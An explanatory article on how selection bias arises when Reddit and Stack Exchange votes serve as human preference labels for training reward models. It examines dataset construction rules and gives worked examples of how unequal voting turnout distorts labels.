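# Selection bias when forum votes are used as human preference labels

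## Preference labels, votes and selection bias

Selection bias is the error that arises when the people who supply data differ, in a way that affects the result, from the people the data should describe. Opinion pollsters have worried about it for most of a century, and it now matters in training language models too, because developers have used votes on forums such as Reddit and Stack Exchange as a record of which answers people prefer. Readers of a thread can see which answer has more votes, but not who cast them or how the people who left without voting would have voted.

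A preference label records that one of two responses to the same prompt is preferred. A vote-based label is a preference label that a developer infers from the vote totals of two answers in the same thread. The total is usually the net score, which is upvotes minus downvotes plus any constant the platform adds. *WorldPM* (2025), a study of preference models trained on forum data, paired any two Stack Exchange replies whose scores differed, so a one-vote difference was enough.

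### From pairs to a reward model

Developers use preference labels in reinforcement learning from human feedback. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect preference labels and train a reward model on them. Finally, they adjust the language model so that the reward model gives its outputs higher scores.

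A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, the score r. To learn scores from pairs, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, under which each response has a hidden strength and the stronger one wins more often, though not always. For responses A and B, the probability that a judge prefers A is

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

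where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). Only the gap between the scores counts. Equal scores give a probability of 50 percent, a lead of one point gives 73 percent, and a lead of two gives 88 percent. Training then minimises the average, over all the labelled pairs, of the loss

L = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

The loss is 0.13 if the chosen response is two points ahead and 2.13 if it is two points behind. In the second case, training pushes the scores towards the recorded order.

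This loss does not depend on who made the choice. If many people label the same pair and 70 percent pick A, the loss is smallest when A scores 0.85 points higher than B, because the formula converts that gap to 70 percent. If the labels came from a group in which only 40 percent pick A, the loss would be smallest with B 0.41 points ahead. The reward model therefore reproduces the split among whoever supplied the labels. Labels like those in *WorldPM* are coarser still, since they record only the direction of the difference in each pair, not its size.

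Developers use the scores in several ways. In reinforcement learning, the language model generates responses and an algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. In rejection sampling, the developer generates several responses to each prompt and fine-tunes the model on the best-scoring ones. Best-of-N sampling leaves the model unchanged and returns the highest-scoring of N candidates. Lambert calls the reward signal a proxy objective at best, and warns that a model can over-optimise it. The outputs can therefore reproduce quirks in the labels.

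### Free votes and paid comparisons

The standard way to get preference labels is to pay for them. An assigned rater sees two responses side by side and says which is better. Some interfaces allow ties, while others prevent them by using a scale with an even number of steps. Developers commonly reduce the answer to A or B before training. Lambert puts the cost of serious collection in the hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars, and treats a contract of about $500,000 as a small one.

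Votes already exist in larger quantities than anyone could afford to commission. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, assembled 317 million human judgments on 2.8 million texts. Most came from crowds, including 219 million from engagement with tweets about news and 76 million from upvotes on jokes. They call such judgments "found" rather than "elicited" because nobody asked a rater to compare anything. They justify using found judgments by arguing that people learn the norms of a field in much the same way, by watching what it rewards. The argument has some merit, since a voter had their own reason to read the thread and was not trying to please a researcher.

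A developer who uses forum votes instead of paid raters gives up control over the comparison. A paid rater weighs both answers, whereas a forum vote applies to only one, and the voter may never have seen the other or may have upvoted both. The developer's script later compares the two totals, which come from overlapping groups of voters.

Paid labels are also imperfect. Lambert lists as open questions who the raters are and how few people can represent a population. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that many annotations are not preferences, because people readily answer questions on which they have no settled view. When the researchers filtered out highly inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6 percent of prompts. A developer who hires raters can still list whom they asked and count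 how many declined, which is not possible with forum votes.

### From reader to vote

Survey researchers use the total survey error framework, which Groves and Lyberg (2010) review in *Total survey error*, to classify the ways a survey in practice differs from an ideal random sample. The framework separates representation error, which concerns who is in the data, from measurement error, which concerns whether the answers capture what the researcher wanted to know. In *TED-On*, Sen, Flöck and colleagues (2019) adapted it to the traces people leave on online platforms, including votes.

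The standard example of selection bias is the 1936 *Literary Digest* poll, which Sarig, Galili and Eilat (2023) describe in *balance*, a paper on software for reweighting surveys. The magazine wrote to 10 million Americans, received about 2.4 million replies, and predicted that Alf Landon would beat Franklin Roosevelt. Roosevelt won more than 60 percent of the vote. The mailing list came from magazine readers, telephone lists and club memberships, so it missed many poorer voters. This is coverage error, which occurs when part of the target population (the people whose preferences the result should represent) could not have taken part. Later researchers attribute most of the error to nonresponse bias, which occurs when people who could have taken part but didn't would have answered differently from those who did. People who strongly disliked Roosevelt were more eager to reply.

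The poll's size did not help. A larger sample reduces sampling error, the chance variation from picking only some names on a list, but it does not correct for an unrepresentative list or unrepresentative replies.

A developer who uses forum votes as preference labels must first choose the target population. If the developer only wants to know what Stack Overflow's voters approve of, those voters are the population and there is no representation error. But suppose the developer wants a model that gives good programming help to everyone who will use it, including a hospital analyst who writes a few scripts a month. Five things must then happen before the analyst's preference can enter a label.

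*Using the platform.* If the analyst has no account, the vote can never exist. Sen and colleagues call the resulting mismatch platform coverage error.

*Opening the thread.* The analyst receives no invitation and reaches the thread only if a search or link leads there. Survey researchers would class someone who never arrives as a noncontact, a form of nonresponse.

A reader who finds a working fix at the top of the page may never reach the fourth answer, which makes the reader a noncontact for that answer, in survey terms. This effect of an answer's position is substantial enough that *Counterfactual Voting Adjustment for Quality Assessment and Fairer Voting in Online Platforms* (2025) estimates it separately for 120 Stack Exchange communities, together with herding, the tendency of voters to follow earlier votes.

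Stack Overflow historically required 15 reputation points to upvote and 125 to downvote, before it opened "free votes" to newer users (Stack Overflow, 2025). Under the old rule, a user who had never posted could not vote, which is another case of coverage error. A user with 50 points could upvote an answer but not downvote one, so the upvotes and downvotes in a net score from those years come from different groups of users. Reputation also depends on how earlier voters rated a user's posts, so existing voters partly determine who else can vote.

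*Choosing to vote.* Many people read a useful post and leave without voting, which is a form of nonresponse. This biases the result only if they would have voted differently from those who did vote, so a low voting rate is a sign of possible bias but doesn't show how large the bias is.

These categories are harder to tell apart in data than in theory. Sen and colleagues point out that a user whom the platform discourages from leaving any relevant trace looks exactly like a person the platform never covered.

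A person's voting propensity is the probability that they vote on a given answer. It is the product of their chances of passing each of the five stages, given that they passed the earlier ones, so modest differences compound. If members of one group are 1.5 times as likely as members of another to pass each stage, they are about 7.6 times as likely to vote. People also vote more than once across a dataset. Sen and colleagues warn that researchers who collect traces instead of people will over-represent the most active users. This applies to vote totals because each vote is a trace.

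Forum voters are an opt-in sample because they choose to take part rather than being drawn at random. An archive of every vote ever cast on a site is still an opt-in sample, since it covers only the people who chose to vote.

### What a vote expresses

Even if every member of the target population voted, the label could still contain measurement error, because a vote might express something other than the preference the developer cares about.

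Reddit's official guidance tells users to upvote what contributes to the discussion and not to downvote something merely because they dislike it, but users can ignore this. Lu (2026), in *Advice perceptions and upvote pragmatics*, showed 180 people a Reddit-style page with a request for advice about a family conflict and one reply, then asked how they would vote and why. Of the 147 who chose to upvote, 56 said they agreed with the advice, 47 found it valuable and 39 liked it. One upvoter called the advice "comforting but not that helpful". Another 22 participants would not have voted, some because they felt they knew too little about the situation to judge. The study used a single scenario on an imitation page, so the proportions may not hold for live threads, let alone programming questions. It still shows that people can upvote the same reply for different reasons.

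Some sites also use votes for administration. A Stack Overflow help page describes voting as the main way the community governs itself day to day, because votes decide who gains editing and moderating powers. Voting partly to reward a reliable contributor suits that purpose, but such a vote is a poor record of which answer a stranger would prefer to read.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Giving more weight to under-represented groups can reduce representation error, but a vote for the funnier answer still does not show which answer is more accurate.

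### Ignorable and nonignorable selection

Not all self-selection is equally harmful. Selection is ignorable if, once measured characteristics are held fixed, it is unrelated to the preference itself. *Survey data integration for distribution function and quantile estimation* gives the condition in symbols. With X for the measured characteristics and Y for the answer,

Pr(in the sample | X, Y) = Pr(in the sample | X).

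Suppose an employer leaves comment cards in the canteen asking whether the meal times suit the staff. Half the staff work days and half work nights. Eighty percent of the day shift and 40 percent of the night shift are satisfied, so the true figure is 60 percent. The cards sit where the day shift walks past, and 90 of the 100 returned are from day workers, which produces a figure of 76 percent. Within each shift, satisfied and dissatisfied workers are equally likely to fill in a card, so an employer who knows each worker's shift can recover the true figure of 60 percent by giving the two shifts equal weight.

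People tend to write restaurant reviews after a wonderful or dreadful meal rather than an ordinary one. Knowing the reviewers' ages and incomes does not solve the problem, because one of two diners with the same age and income may write a review precisely because the meal was dreadful. Selection like this, which is still related to opinion after the measured characteristics are held fixed, is called nonignorable.

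Forum votes probably involve both kinds of selection. Whether someone uses a programming site may depend largely on occupation and language, which a researcher could in principle measure. Whether a reader votes is more likely to depend on what they thought of the answer. Even the first kind of selection is ignorable only when the characteristics it depends on have been measured, and vote totals don't include voters' ages, countries or occupations.

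Vote-based labels may not represent the preferences of the target population, and any mismatch is hard to detect or correct. *Accounting for non-response bias using participation incentives and survey design* states that researchers generally cannot test directly why answers are missing, because nobody observes the answers of people who did not respond. According to *Sensitivity analysis of selection bias*, correction requires additional information about the people who were not selected. The votes do not contain this information, so determining whose preferences the labels represent, and detecting or correcting a mismatch, requires evidence from outside the thread.

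## How forum votes were turned into training labels

Vote-based labels depend on developers as well as voters. A developer starts with a copy of a forum's threads and writes rules for which threads to include, how to convert votes into a score and which pairs of answers to keep. Applying these rules adds a second round of selection to an already opt-in sample. Developers have written quite different rules, so the same thread can produce opposite labels depending on who processed it.

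An early large example is *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), from the AI company Anthropic. The researchers wanted good reward models without paying for millions of comparisons, so they added a stage called preference model pre-training, in which the model trains on millions of public pairs before training on the few thousand that people labelled for the purpose. They prepared 5.8 million pairs from Stack Exchange, the network of question-and-answer sites that includes Stack Overflow, and 1.1 million from Reddit. Another 1.4 million came from Wikipedia edits that reverted vandalism, which involve no votes.

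### From votes to a score

On Stack Exchange, the person who asked the question can mark one answer as accepted. Askell and colleagues gave each answer the score

s = round(log₂(1 + upvotes)) + 1 if the asker accepted the answer,

and gave a score of −1 to any answer with a negative total. ("Upvotes" here must mean the net total, since a plain count can't fall below zero.) They then sampled two answers with different scores from each question and skipped questions that had no such pair.

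An accepted answer with 7 upvotes scores 4, because the base-2 logarithm of 8 (the upvotes plus one) is 3 and acceptance adds 1. The logarithm is rounded to the nearest whole number, so an answer that the asker did not accept needs 11 upvotes to match that score and 22 to beat it.

Because scores are rounded, the formula discards some fairly clear comparisons between popular answers but keeps comparisons decided by a single vote. For example, unaccepted answers with 11 and 21 upvotes both score 4, so they can't form a pair, but those with 0 and 1 upvotes score 0 and 1, so they can.

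The scoring formula also gives the asker a great deal of influence. Acceptance adds one point, the same as doubling 1 + upvotes, so it is worth about 8 votes to an answer with 7 upvotes and about 100 votes to an answer with 100. *WorldPM*, which the Qwen team at Alibaba built from about 15 million Stack Exchange pairs, instead counted acceptance as one extra upvote.

If a question has an accepted answer with 7 upvotes and another answer with 10, the accepted answer wins 4 to 3 under Anthropic's formula but loses 8 to 10 under the Qwen team's rule. Either result can be defended. The asker is the one person who certainly tried to solve the problem, but is only one person and may have accepted the first answer that worked. The size of the bonus for acceptance determines how many other voters the asker can overrule.

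Reddit has no equivalent of accepted answers. Askell and colleagues sampled pairs of Reddit threads, each made up of a post and a chain of replies, that were identical except for the last comment. They labelled the thread whose last comment had more upvotes as better. They don't mention requiring a minimum gap in upvotes or adjusting for when each comment was posted.

For pre-training, they usually converted each pair into two judgments, that the winner is good and that the loser is bad. This transferred better to later tasks, but it changes what the votes are taken to mean. An answer with 10 upvotes is labeled "bad" if the script happens to pair it with one that has 30, even though voters only showed that they approved of both.

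### Choosing the threads

Askell and colleagues used Reddit data only from 50 subreddits (Reddit's topic forums) that they believed had the best data. These include AskHistorians and programming, but also Showerthoughts and relationship_advice. They left out AmItheAsshole because it overlapped with one of their later training sets. They also removed deleted comments and comments from bots.

The best-documented rules are those for the *Stanford Human Preferences Dataset (SHP)*, which Ethayarajh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) released. It contains 385,563 pairs of comments from 18 subreddits. They chose subreddits with at least 100,000 subscribers, where posts usually ask a question, readers value answers for being helpful, and answers have some basis beyond personal experience. Only four of the 18 are also on Anthropic's whitelist: askscience, AskHistorians, changemyview and explainlikeimfive.

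Reddit makes it hard to retrieve more than the top 1,000 posts in a subreddit. The compilers therefore started with the 1,000 highest-scoring posts of all time and used Reddit's search to find the 25 posts most similar to each, which gave them up to 7,500 posts per subreddit. The sample is centred on unusually popular questions, which probably attracted a wider audience than the subreddit's ordinary posts.

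Ethayarajh and colleagues also required each post to consist of text rather than a link, date from before 2023, and have a score of at least 10. They excluded edited posts, posts marked as adult content, and posts by moderators or deleted users. They used only comments that replied directly to the post, excluded those by moderators, deleted users or the post's author, and took at most 50 from each post.

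Each comment also needed a score of at least 2. A Reddit score is 1 plus upvotes minus downvotes, so upvotes had to outnumber downvotes. Even the rejected comment in an SHP pair was therefore liked on balance. Because the pairs leave out answers that voters disliked overall, a reward model trained on them has to extrapolate when it scores a response that everyone would have disliked.

An extended version, *SHP-2*, has 4.8 million pairs in 129 subject areas and adds Stack Exchange to Reddit. Its rules for Stack Exchange are looser. A question needs a score of only 5, there is no cap on the number of answers, and an answer may have a negative score. The compilers reasoned that a negative score there usually means the answer is wrong rather than offensive, and that a wrong answer is a useful example of what not to write.

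Whatever the labeling rules, a thread needs two replies with different vote totals to produce a label. The Qwen team found that most Stack Exchange posts have only one reply and that many replies have no upvotes. If the hospital analyst asks about an obscure records system and receives one excellent answer, the thread produces no label, however many people later find it and vote. The labels come instead from questions that several people wanted to answer.

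The Qwen team also chose which forum to use by training trial models on 800,000 pairs each from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Quora. They kept Stack Exchange because its pairs generalised best to other tests. This is a sensible way to choose training data, but it means that benchmark results determined which community's voters *WorldPM* learned from, rather than any view about whose preferences should count.

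### Which comment came first

Earlier comments have more time to collect votes, so a comment may score higher only because it was posted first. Ethayarajh and colleagues therefore kept a pair only if the later comment had the higher score. They argue that if a comment wins despite having had less time, readers probably did prefer it.

Their documentation contradicts itself. The introduction gives the rule as above, but the list of selection criteria requires the reverse, that the preferred comment appeared "no later than" the other one. The data field definitions show that the introduction is correct. One field records how many seconds after the less preferred comment the preferred one appeared, and its value is never negative, so the preferred comment is the later one, apart from any pairs posted in the same second. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024)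 and *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), which both used the data, also describe the rule this way.

A thread with four comments scored 40, 12, 25 and 3, in order of posting, has six possible pairs. The timestamp rule keeps only the pair in which the comment with 25 beats the comment with 12. The top comment, with 40, drops out of the dataset because no later comment scored higher. In any thread, the first eligible comment can enter the data only as a rejected response, and the last only as a chosen one. If scores fall steadily from the first comment to the last, the thread supplies no pairs.

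The missing pairs matter more because early and late comments probably differ. Someone who answers late has had time to write more and to read what others wrote.

Suppose that readers prefer a short answer to a long one 60 percent of the time, regardless of which was posted first, and that the long answer was posted second in 80 of 100 threads because it took longer to write. The rule keeps only the threads in which the later answer won. These are 32 of the 80 threads where the long answer came second (40 percent) and 12 of the 20 where the short answer did (60 percent). The long answer therefore wins 32 of the 44 remaining pairs, or 73 percent. The labels show a stronger preference for long answers than the readers had for short ones, even though the example assumes that the voters were representative and that exposure did not affect their votes.

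The timestamp rule removes one known distortion but can introduce another, whose size depends on how early and late answers differ in the forum. Raw vote totals are still no better, because they favor earlier answers.

### Stories and their length

Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) added to these rules when they built *LitBench*, a more recent dataset for training and testing models that judge creative writing. Its stories come from r/WritingPrompts, a subreddit where one user posts an idea for a story and others write it. The test set has 2,480 pairs of stories from 2023 onwards, and the training set has 43,827 pairs from before 2023.

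Fein and colleagues required each story to have at least 10 upvotes, at least 50 words and no more than 2,048 tokens (the word fragments in which language models read text). They adopted the timestamp rule from SHP. They also required the winner to lead by at least 25 percent of its own upvote total. Since the loser has at least 10 upvotes, the winner must have at least 14. This minimum lead is much stricter than the one-vote difference *WorldPM* required, and it should remove many pairs in which a few chance votes decided the order.

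After these steps, the longer story won in 65 percent of pairs. The researchers treated this as a bias and removed pairs until shorter stories won as often as longer ones, with matching differences in length. A reward model they trained on timestamp-matched pairs without this step strongly favoured the longer story.

The 65 percent could arise because readers enjoy longer stories, or because longer stories take more time to write and so are more likely to be posted second, as in the example above. Balancing the lengths removes the pattern in either case. If readers of r/WritingPrompts do prefer longer stories, the finished dataset no longer records that preference.

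Fein and colleagues also give a rare indication of how much such rules discard. For comparison, they built a version of the training data with 395,000 pairs, using only the ten-upvote minimum and the required gap. The full set of rules left about one-ninth as many. People who voted on the discarded pairs took part as much as the other voters, but their votes on those pairs did not affect the labels.

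### One thread, many pairs

A thread with n comments has n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, so 2 comments give one pair, 5 give 10, and 50 give 1,225. The timestamp rule and minimum scores keep the actual number in SHP well below this, but busy threads still contribute far more pairs than quiet ones.

An upvote can affect more labels in a thread with more eligible comments. In a thread with two, it can affect one label, and in a thread with 50, it can affect up to 49. Because training minimises the average loss over pairs, people who vote in crowded threads have more influence on the reward model than people who vote in quiet ones.

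It also affects which subjects dominate. The pair counts that Ethayarajh and colleagues publish for each subreddit give these shares:

| Subreddit | Pairs | Share of SHP |
|---|---:|---:|
| askengineers | 62,888 | 16.3% |
| askculinary | 50,367 | 13.1% |
| askbaking | 47,647 | 12.4% |
| changemyview | 41,646 | 10.8% |
| askacademia | 35,253 | 9.1% |
| asksciencefiction | 32,945 | 8.5% |
| legaladvice | 23,287 | 6.0% |
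| explainlikeimfive | 21,676 | 5.6% |
| askscience | 15,192 | 3.9% |
| askphilosophy | 11,592 | 3.0% |
| askhr | 9,331 | 2.4% |
| askphysics | 8,360 | 2.2% |
| askdocs | 7,219 | 1.9% |
| askanthropology | 4,381 | 1.1% |
| askvet | 3,694 | 1.0% |
| askhistorians | 3,541 | 0.9% |
| askcarguys | 3,503 | 0.9% |
| asksocialscience | 3,041 | 0.8% |

The two cooking forums supply a quarter of the pairs, and AskHistorians supplies less than 1 percent. Medical questions in askdocs account for under 2 percent, a smaller share than questions about science fiction. An equal split would have given each subreddit 5.6 percent. A developer who trains a general assistant on all of SHP inadvertently gives the people who vote on baking questions more than six times the weight of the people who vote on medical ones.

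Capping the number of pairs from each thread is a simple way to even out the weight of threads in a dataset. Askell and colleagues took one pair per Stack Exchange question. *StackExchange Paired*, a dataset hosted by the AI company Hugging Face, allows at most 10, so a question with 50 answers can contribute no more pairs than a question with five. Ethayarajh and colleagues leave the choice to users but advise limiting the number of pairs from each post so that a model doesn't overfit to a few threads. In one experiment, they allowed five pairs per post and required the winner to have at least twice the loser's score. Threads that produced no pairs are still missing from a capped dataset.

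### What developers used the labels for

Whether these choices create a bias depends on what the developer wants the model to do. Hugging Face's engineers used the Stack Exchange pairs to build StackLLaMA, a version of Meta's LLaMA language model that answers Stack Exchange questions. They inferred users' preferences from the scores, trained the reward model on 100,000 pairs and tested it on another 50,000, according to *Using LLaMA models with TRL*.

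In *Llama-se-rm-peft*, the documentation for that reward model, Beeching, Belkada and colleagues (2023) describe the aim as producing answers that Stack Exchange would have rated more highly. The site's voters are the target population here, but the pair rules still determine which of their judgments the model is trained on. *Stack-Llama-2*, a successor, has the same aim but uses direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model on the pairs without a separate reward model.

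Meta used forum votes for a broader purpose, to help build Llama 2-Chat, a general assistant. *Llama 2* (2023) lists 2.92 million comparisons for reward modelling, of which 1,038,480 came from Stack Exchange and 74,882 from SHP. Together these make up 38 percent of the total and about three-quarters of the comparisons from public datasets. Most of the rest came from annotators who followed Meta's guidelines.

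Meta's researchers first used the public data to start training the reward models while they collected their own. They kept it because they saw no harm to the results and thought it might make the reward model harder to exploit. The models trained on a different share than the 38 percent because the helpfulness reward model, for instance, used all of Meta's own helpfulness comparisons but only a sample of the public ones.

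Ethayarajh and colleagues, who compiled SHP, state that Reddit users do not represent the wider population and that no demographic information is available for individual subreddits. They intend the label to reflect helpfulness, and advise against using it to teach a model to avoid harm. They add that the preferred comment is not necessarily the more factual one, because most comments cite no sources. They name AskHistorians as an exception, since its moderators expect citations, but it supplies less than 1% of the pairs. They also note that voters can see a comment's current score, so the label may differ from the one independent votes would have produced.

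Later papers don't always repeat these qualifications. *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) lists SHP among human-labelled datasets, which it calls the "gold standard" for capturing human judgments directly, although SHP's voters were never asked to compare two comments. *Pref-CTRL* (2026) describes the preferred response simply as the higher-rated comment. That description doesn't tell readers that the dataset leaves out pairs in which the earlier comment scored higher.

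Researchers still train models on forum votes. *EnGRICH* (2026), which trains a reward model to write out its judgments, includes pairs from the LitBench training set in its data and uses the LitBench test set as one of its benchmarks. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) also evaluates on LitBench and describes the labels more explicitly, listing their source as "human upvote count". Other benchmarks in the same list have labels from a single person or from a majority of annotators.

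## How self-selected voting can change a label

In a hypothetical thread with two answers, 600 of the 1,000 people in the target population prefer answer A and 400 prefer answer B. Everyone reads both answers, and anyone who votes gives one upvote to the answer they prefer. Five percent of A's supporters and 10 percent of B's supporters vote. A gets 30 votes and B gets 40, so the developer's script records B as the preferred answer, even though 60 percent of the population prefers A.

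Every voter in this example is sincere, and the script counts the votes correctly. The label is wrong only because A's supporters and B's supporters vote at different rates. B's supporters might be more likely to have an account, to scroll down the page or to care enough to click, but whatever the reason, the outcome is the same as long as 10 percent of them vote.

### When the label flips

Write N_A and N_B for the number of people who prefer each answer, and v_A and v_B for their voting propensities. On average, A gets N_A × v_A votes and B gets N_B × v_B. If more people prefer A, B still wins the vote when

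v_B / v_A > N_A / N_B.

In the example, A has 1.5 times as many supporters as B, but B's supporters are twice as likely to vote, which is enough to flip the label. If only 7 percent of B's supporters had voted, A would have won 30 to 28.

Unequal turnout therefore changes the label only when it outweighs the majority. If people prefer one answer by 90 to 10, the minority must be more than nine times as likely to vote to reverse the label, but at 52 to 48 a difference of just over 8 percent is enough. The labels most at risk are those on which people are closely divided. One such error matters little, since nearly half the population prefers the answer that won, but a large dataset can contain many errors in the same direction.

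The condition depends on the ratio of the two turnout rates, not on their level. If half of A's supporters and all of B's supporters voted, B would win by 400 to 300, even though 70 percent of the population had voted.

A developer can't check the condition directly, because N_A and N_B are unknown, but it can be restated using the votes. B's win is misleading if B's supporters were more than 40/30, or 1.33, times as likely to vote as A's. This threshold is the ratio of B's votes to A's, so requiring a larger lead provides a larger safety margin. LitBench required the winner to lead by at least 25 percent of its own total, a ratio of 4 to 3, so the example would just pass. In this simple setting, the rule protects against propensity ratios of up to 1.33. The twofold lead that SHP required in one experiment protects against ratios of up to 2. Under a rule like that of *WorldPM*, which accepted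 a one-vote difference, a win by 40 to 39 is unsafe if the winner's supporters were even 3 percent more likely to vote.

### The extra term in the reward

Suppose the developer trains a reward model on the individual votes, treating each as a choice between A and B. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the score gap that reproduces a split in opinion is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two sides. The population's split gives log(600/400), which is 0.405 in favour of A. The votes give log(30/40), which is −0.288. The difference between the two is the logarithm of the propensity ratio:

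learned gap = log(N_A / N_B) + log(v_A / v_B) = 0.405 − 0.693 = −0.288.

This is an application of Bayes' rule. Fithian and Hastie (2013), in *Local case-control sampling*, derive it for classifiers trained on a subset of the data that deliberately over-represents the rarer outcome. The log-odds in the subset equal the log-odds in the full data plus the log of the ratio between the two outcomes' selection probabilities, even when that ratio varies with the features of each case. Fithian and Hastie can subtract the extra term because they chose the selection probabilities, but a developer who downloads votes does not know them.

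Economists find the same shift when they model choices such as taking the train or driving. *The estimation of Generalized Extreme Value models from choice-based samples* (Bierlaire, Bolduc and McFadden, 2006) examines samples that people entered partly because of what they chose. If the researcher ignores this in a standard logit model, of which Bradley-Terry is a two-option version, the constant for each option moves by the log of its sampling probability. The researcher can estimate only the sum of the original constant and that log from the data. Similarly, training a reward model on votes recovers r + log v for each response, where r is the score that reflects the population's preferences and v is the probability that someone who prefers that response votes. If v is the same for every response, it cancels, because only differences between scores matter.

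In the travel model, this bias is fairly easy to contain. The train is always the same option, so its constant absorbs the whole shift, and the estimated effect of a longer journey stays correct. A reward model has no separate constant for each response, because it must score responses that nobody has written yet. It scores them from the text alone, so the extra term's effect on the model depends on whether voting propensity is related to the text.

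If there is no relation, the term acts as noise. For example, many threads might have the same 600 to 400 split, with A's supporters twice as likely to vote in half of the threads and B's supporters twice as likely in the other half. A then gets 75 percent of the votes in the first half and 43 percent in the second. The average over threads is 59 percent, which corresponds to a gap of 0.36. The model learns a preference in the right direction but slightly weaker than the true 0.405.

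Suppose that people who prefer an answer containing a joke are always twice as likely to vote as people who prefer its plain rival. Every joke then adds 0.693 to the learned score. If readers like the two answers equally, the one with the joke gets two-thirds of the votes, and the plain answer wins only if readers prefer it by more than 2 to 1. Collecting more threads makes the estimate of 0.693 more precise but doesn't remove the bias. A confident opening would have the same effect if it prompted people who agree with it to vote. The bias comes from higher turnout among one answer's supporters, so a joke that raised turnout by the same proportion on both sides would leave the gap unchanged.

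Researchers studying chatbot feedback treat this kind of dependence as a problem. According to *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026), users copy satisfying answers to factual questions but rarely copy replies in open conversation, whether or not they are satisfied, so a model that treated copying as approval would underrate conversation. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) starts from the premise that dissatisfied users are more likely to leave feedback, which often covers less than a few percent of interactions. Both papers use these patterns to motivate models that estimate propensities, so they make the joke example plausible but don't show how large the effect is on a forum.

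### Net scores and win-or-lose labels

In real voting, users vote on each answer separately rather than choosing between two. *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (2016) explains that a Reddit user may vote once, up or down, on any post. Someone who upvotes both answers adds one to each total, so the difference stays the same. Someone who upvotes one answer and downvotes the other changes the difference by two.

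The flip condition still applies when people can also downvote, with one change. Each group's voting propensity becomes the average number of votes its members cast that help their side, counting upvotes for their favourite and downvotes for the other answer. A readiness to downvote therefore has a similar effect to higher turnout. Suppose 30 people upvote A and 40 upvote B, and 12 of the 30 also downvote B. B's net score falls from 40 to 28, and A wins by 30 to 28, although the same 70 people took part.

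The formula for the learned gap does not always apply to net scores, because they can be zero or negative, and the logarithm of their ratio then has no meaning. People who upvote both answers also pull the ratio towards 1 without changing the difference. With 40 such people, the totals in the original example become 70 and 80. The example also assumes that everyone read both answers. If many readers saw only one, its total partly measures how many people saw it.

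A second departure arises because the scripts usually keep only the winner of each pair. A reward model trained on many such labels learns how often an answer wins the vote count rather than the share of people who prefer it. If the example were repeated across many threads and each person decided independently whether to vote, B would win about 88 percent of the time and A about 10 percent, with a few ties. Excluding ties, those results correspond to a gap of about −2.2, nearly eight times the −0.288 from individual votes.

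In *How many labelers do you have?*, Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2022) study a simplified model in which all labelers apply the same underlying rule with some error. They prove that training on every individual label recovers the correct scale for the scores, while training on majority labels gives scores that grow roughly with the square root of the number of labelers, which makes the model's predictions too confident.

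Cheng and colleagues also find that majority labels hold up better when the developer has the wrong model of how labelers make errors. But their model assumes that each labeler is more likely to be right than wrong, and the votes here violate that assumption. In the example, a voter picked at random has a 57 percent chance of preferring B, so taking the majority amplifies the error.

Keeping only the winner of each thread also makes noise more harmful. When the turnout advantage alternates between A and B across threads, each wins nearly all the large threads in which it has the advantage. The labels then split evenly and the learned gap is close to zero, even though the individual votes preserved most of the preference for A.

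### What 70 votes are worth

The votes put support for A at 43 percent when the true figure is 60. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives an identity that breaks any error of this kind into three factors:

error = ρ × √((N − n) / n) × σ.

N is the size of the target population, and n is the size of the sample. σ is the standard deviation of the opinion across the population, which measures how divided people are. For a yes-or-no opinion that 60 percent hold, σ is √(0.6 × 0.4), or about 0.49. ρ, the data defect correlation, is the correlation across the whole population between being in the sample and holding the opinion. Under simple random sampling, ρ averages zero and stays very close to zero when the population is large.

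The identity is exact because it follows from the definition of an average. It holds however people came to be in the sample, as long as the recorded opinions are their real ones.

For a yes-or-no opinion, Meng connects ρ to the difference between the two propensities. With s for the share who prefer A and f for the share of the population who vote,

ρ = (v_A − v_B) × √(s(1 − s) / (f(1 − f))).

In the example, f is 0.07, so ρ = −0.05 × √(0.24 / 0.0651) = −0.096. The identity then gives −0.096 × 3.645 × 0.49 = −0.171, the 17-point error.

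When only 7 percent of people vote and 60 percent prefer A, the correlation between voting and preferring A can't fall below −0.34, the value it would reach if all 70 votes went to B. The usual scale from −1 to 1 is therefore misleading for a correlation of −0.096, which would count as weak in most research.

The identity also leads to an effective sample size, which is the size of a simple random sample that would have the same mean squared error. It is approximately

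n_eff ≈ (f / (1 − f)) / ρ²,

which gives 0.0753 / 0.0092, or about 8. The 70 votes estimate support for A about as accurately as the answers of eight people picked at random. Survey researchers also use the term "effective sample size" for a different quantity, the loss of precision from unequal weights. As *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) points out, that older measure does not account for selection bias that remains.

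If the aim is to decide which answer is preferred, the comparison with eight people overstates the value of the votes. A majority of eight random people would favour A about 59 percent of the time and B 17 percent of the time, with an even split the other 23 percent. The votes favour B about 88 percent of the time. The developer would do better to ask one person chosen at random, who would pick A 60 percent of the time.

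### Why more votes do not help

As with the *Literary Digest* poll, more responses reduce chance error but not the error that comes from unequal propensities.

If the same thread reaches 100,000 people with the same preferences and propensities to vote, A gets 3,000 votes and B gets 4,000. Support for A among voters is still 43 percent, and the 7,000 votes are still only about as accurate as eight random responses, but the estimate looks more precise. A standard 95 percent confidence interval runs from 31 to 54 percent with 70 votes and from 42 to 44 percent with 7,000. Both intervals miss the true figure of 60 percent, though the narrower one looks far more trustworthy. The chance that B wins the count also rises, from 88 percent to near certainty. Meng uses the term "Big Data Paradox" for this tendency of larger datasets to make people more confident in a wrong answer.

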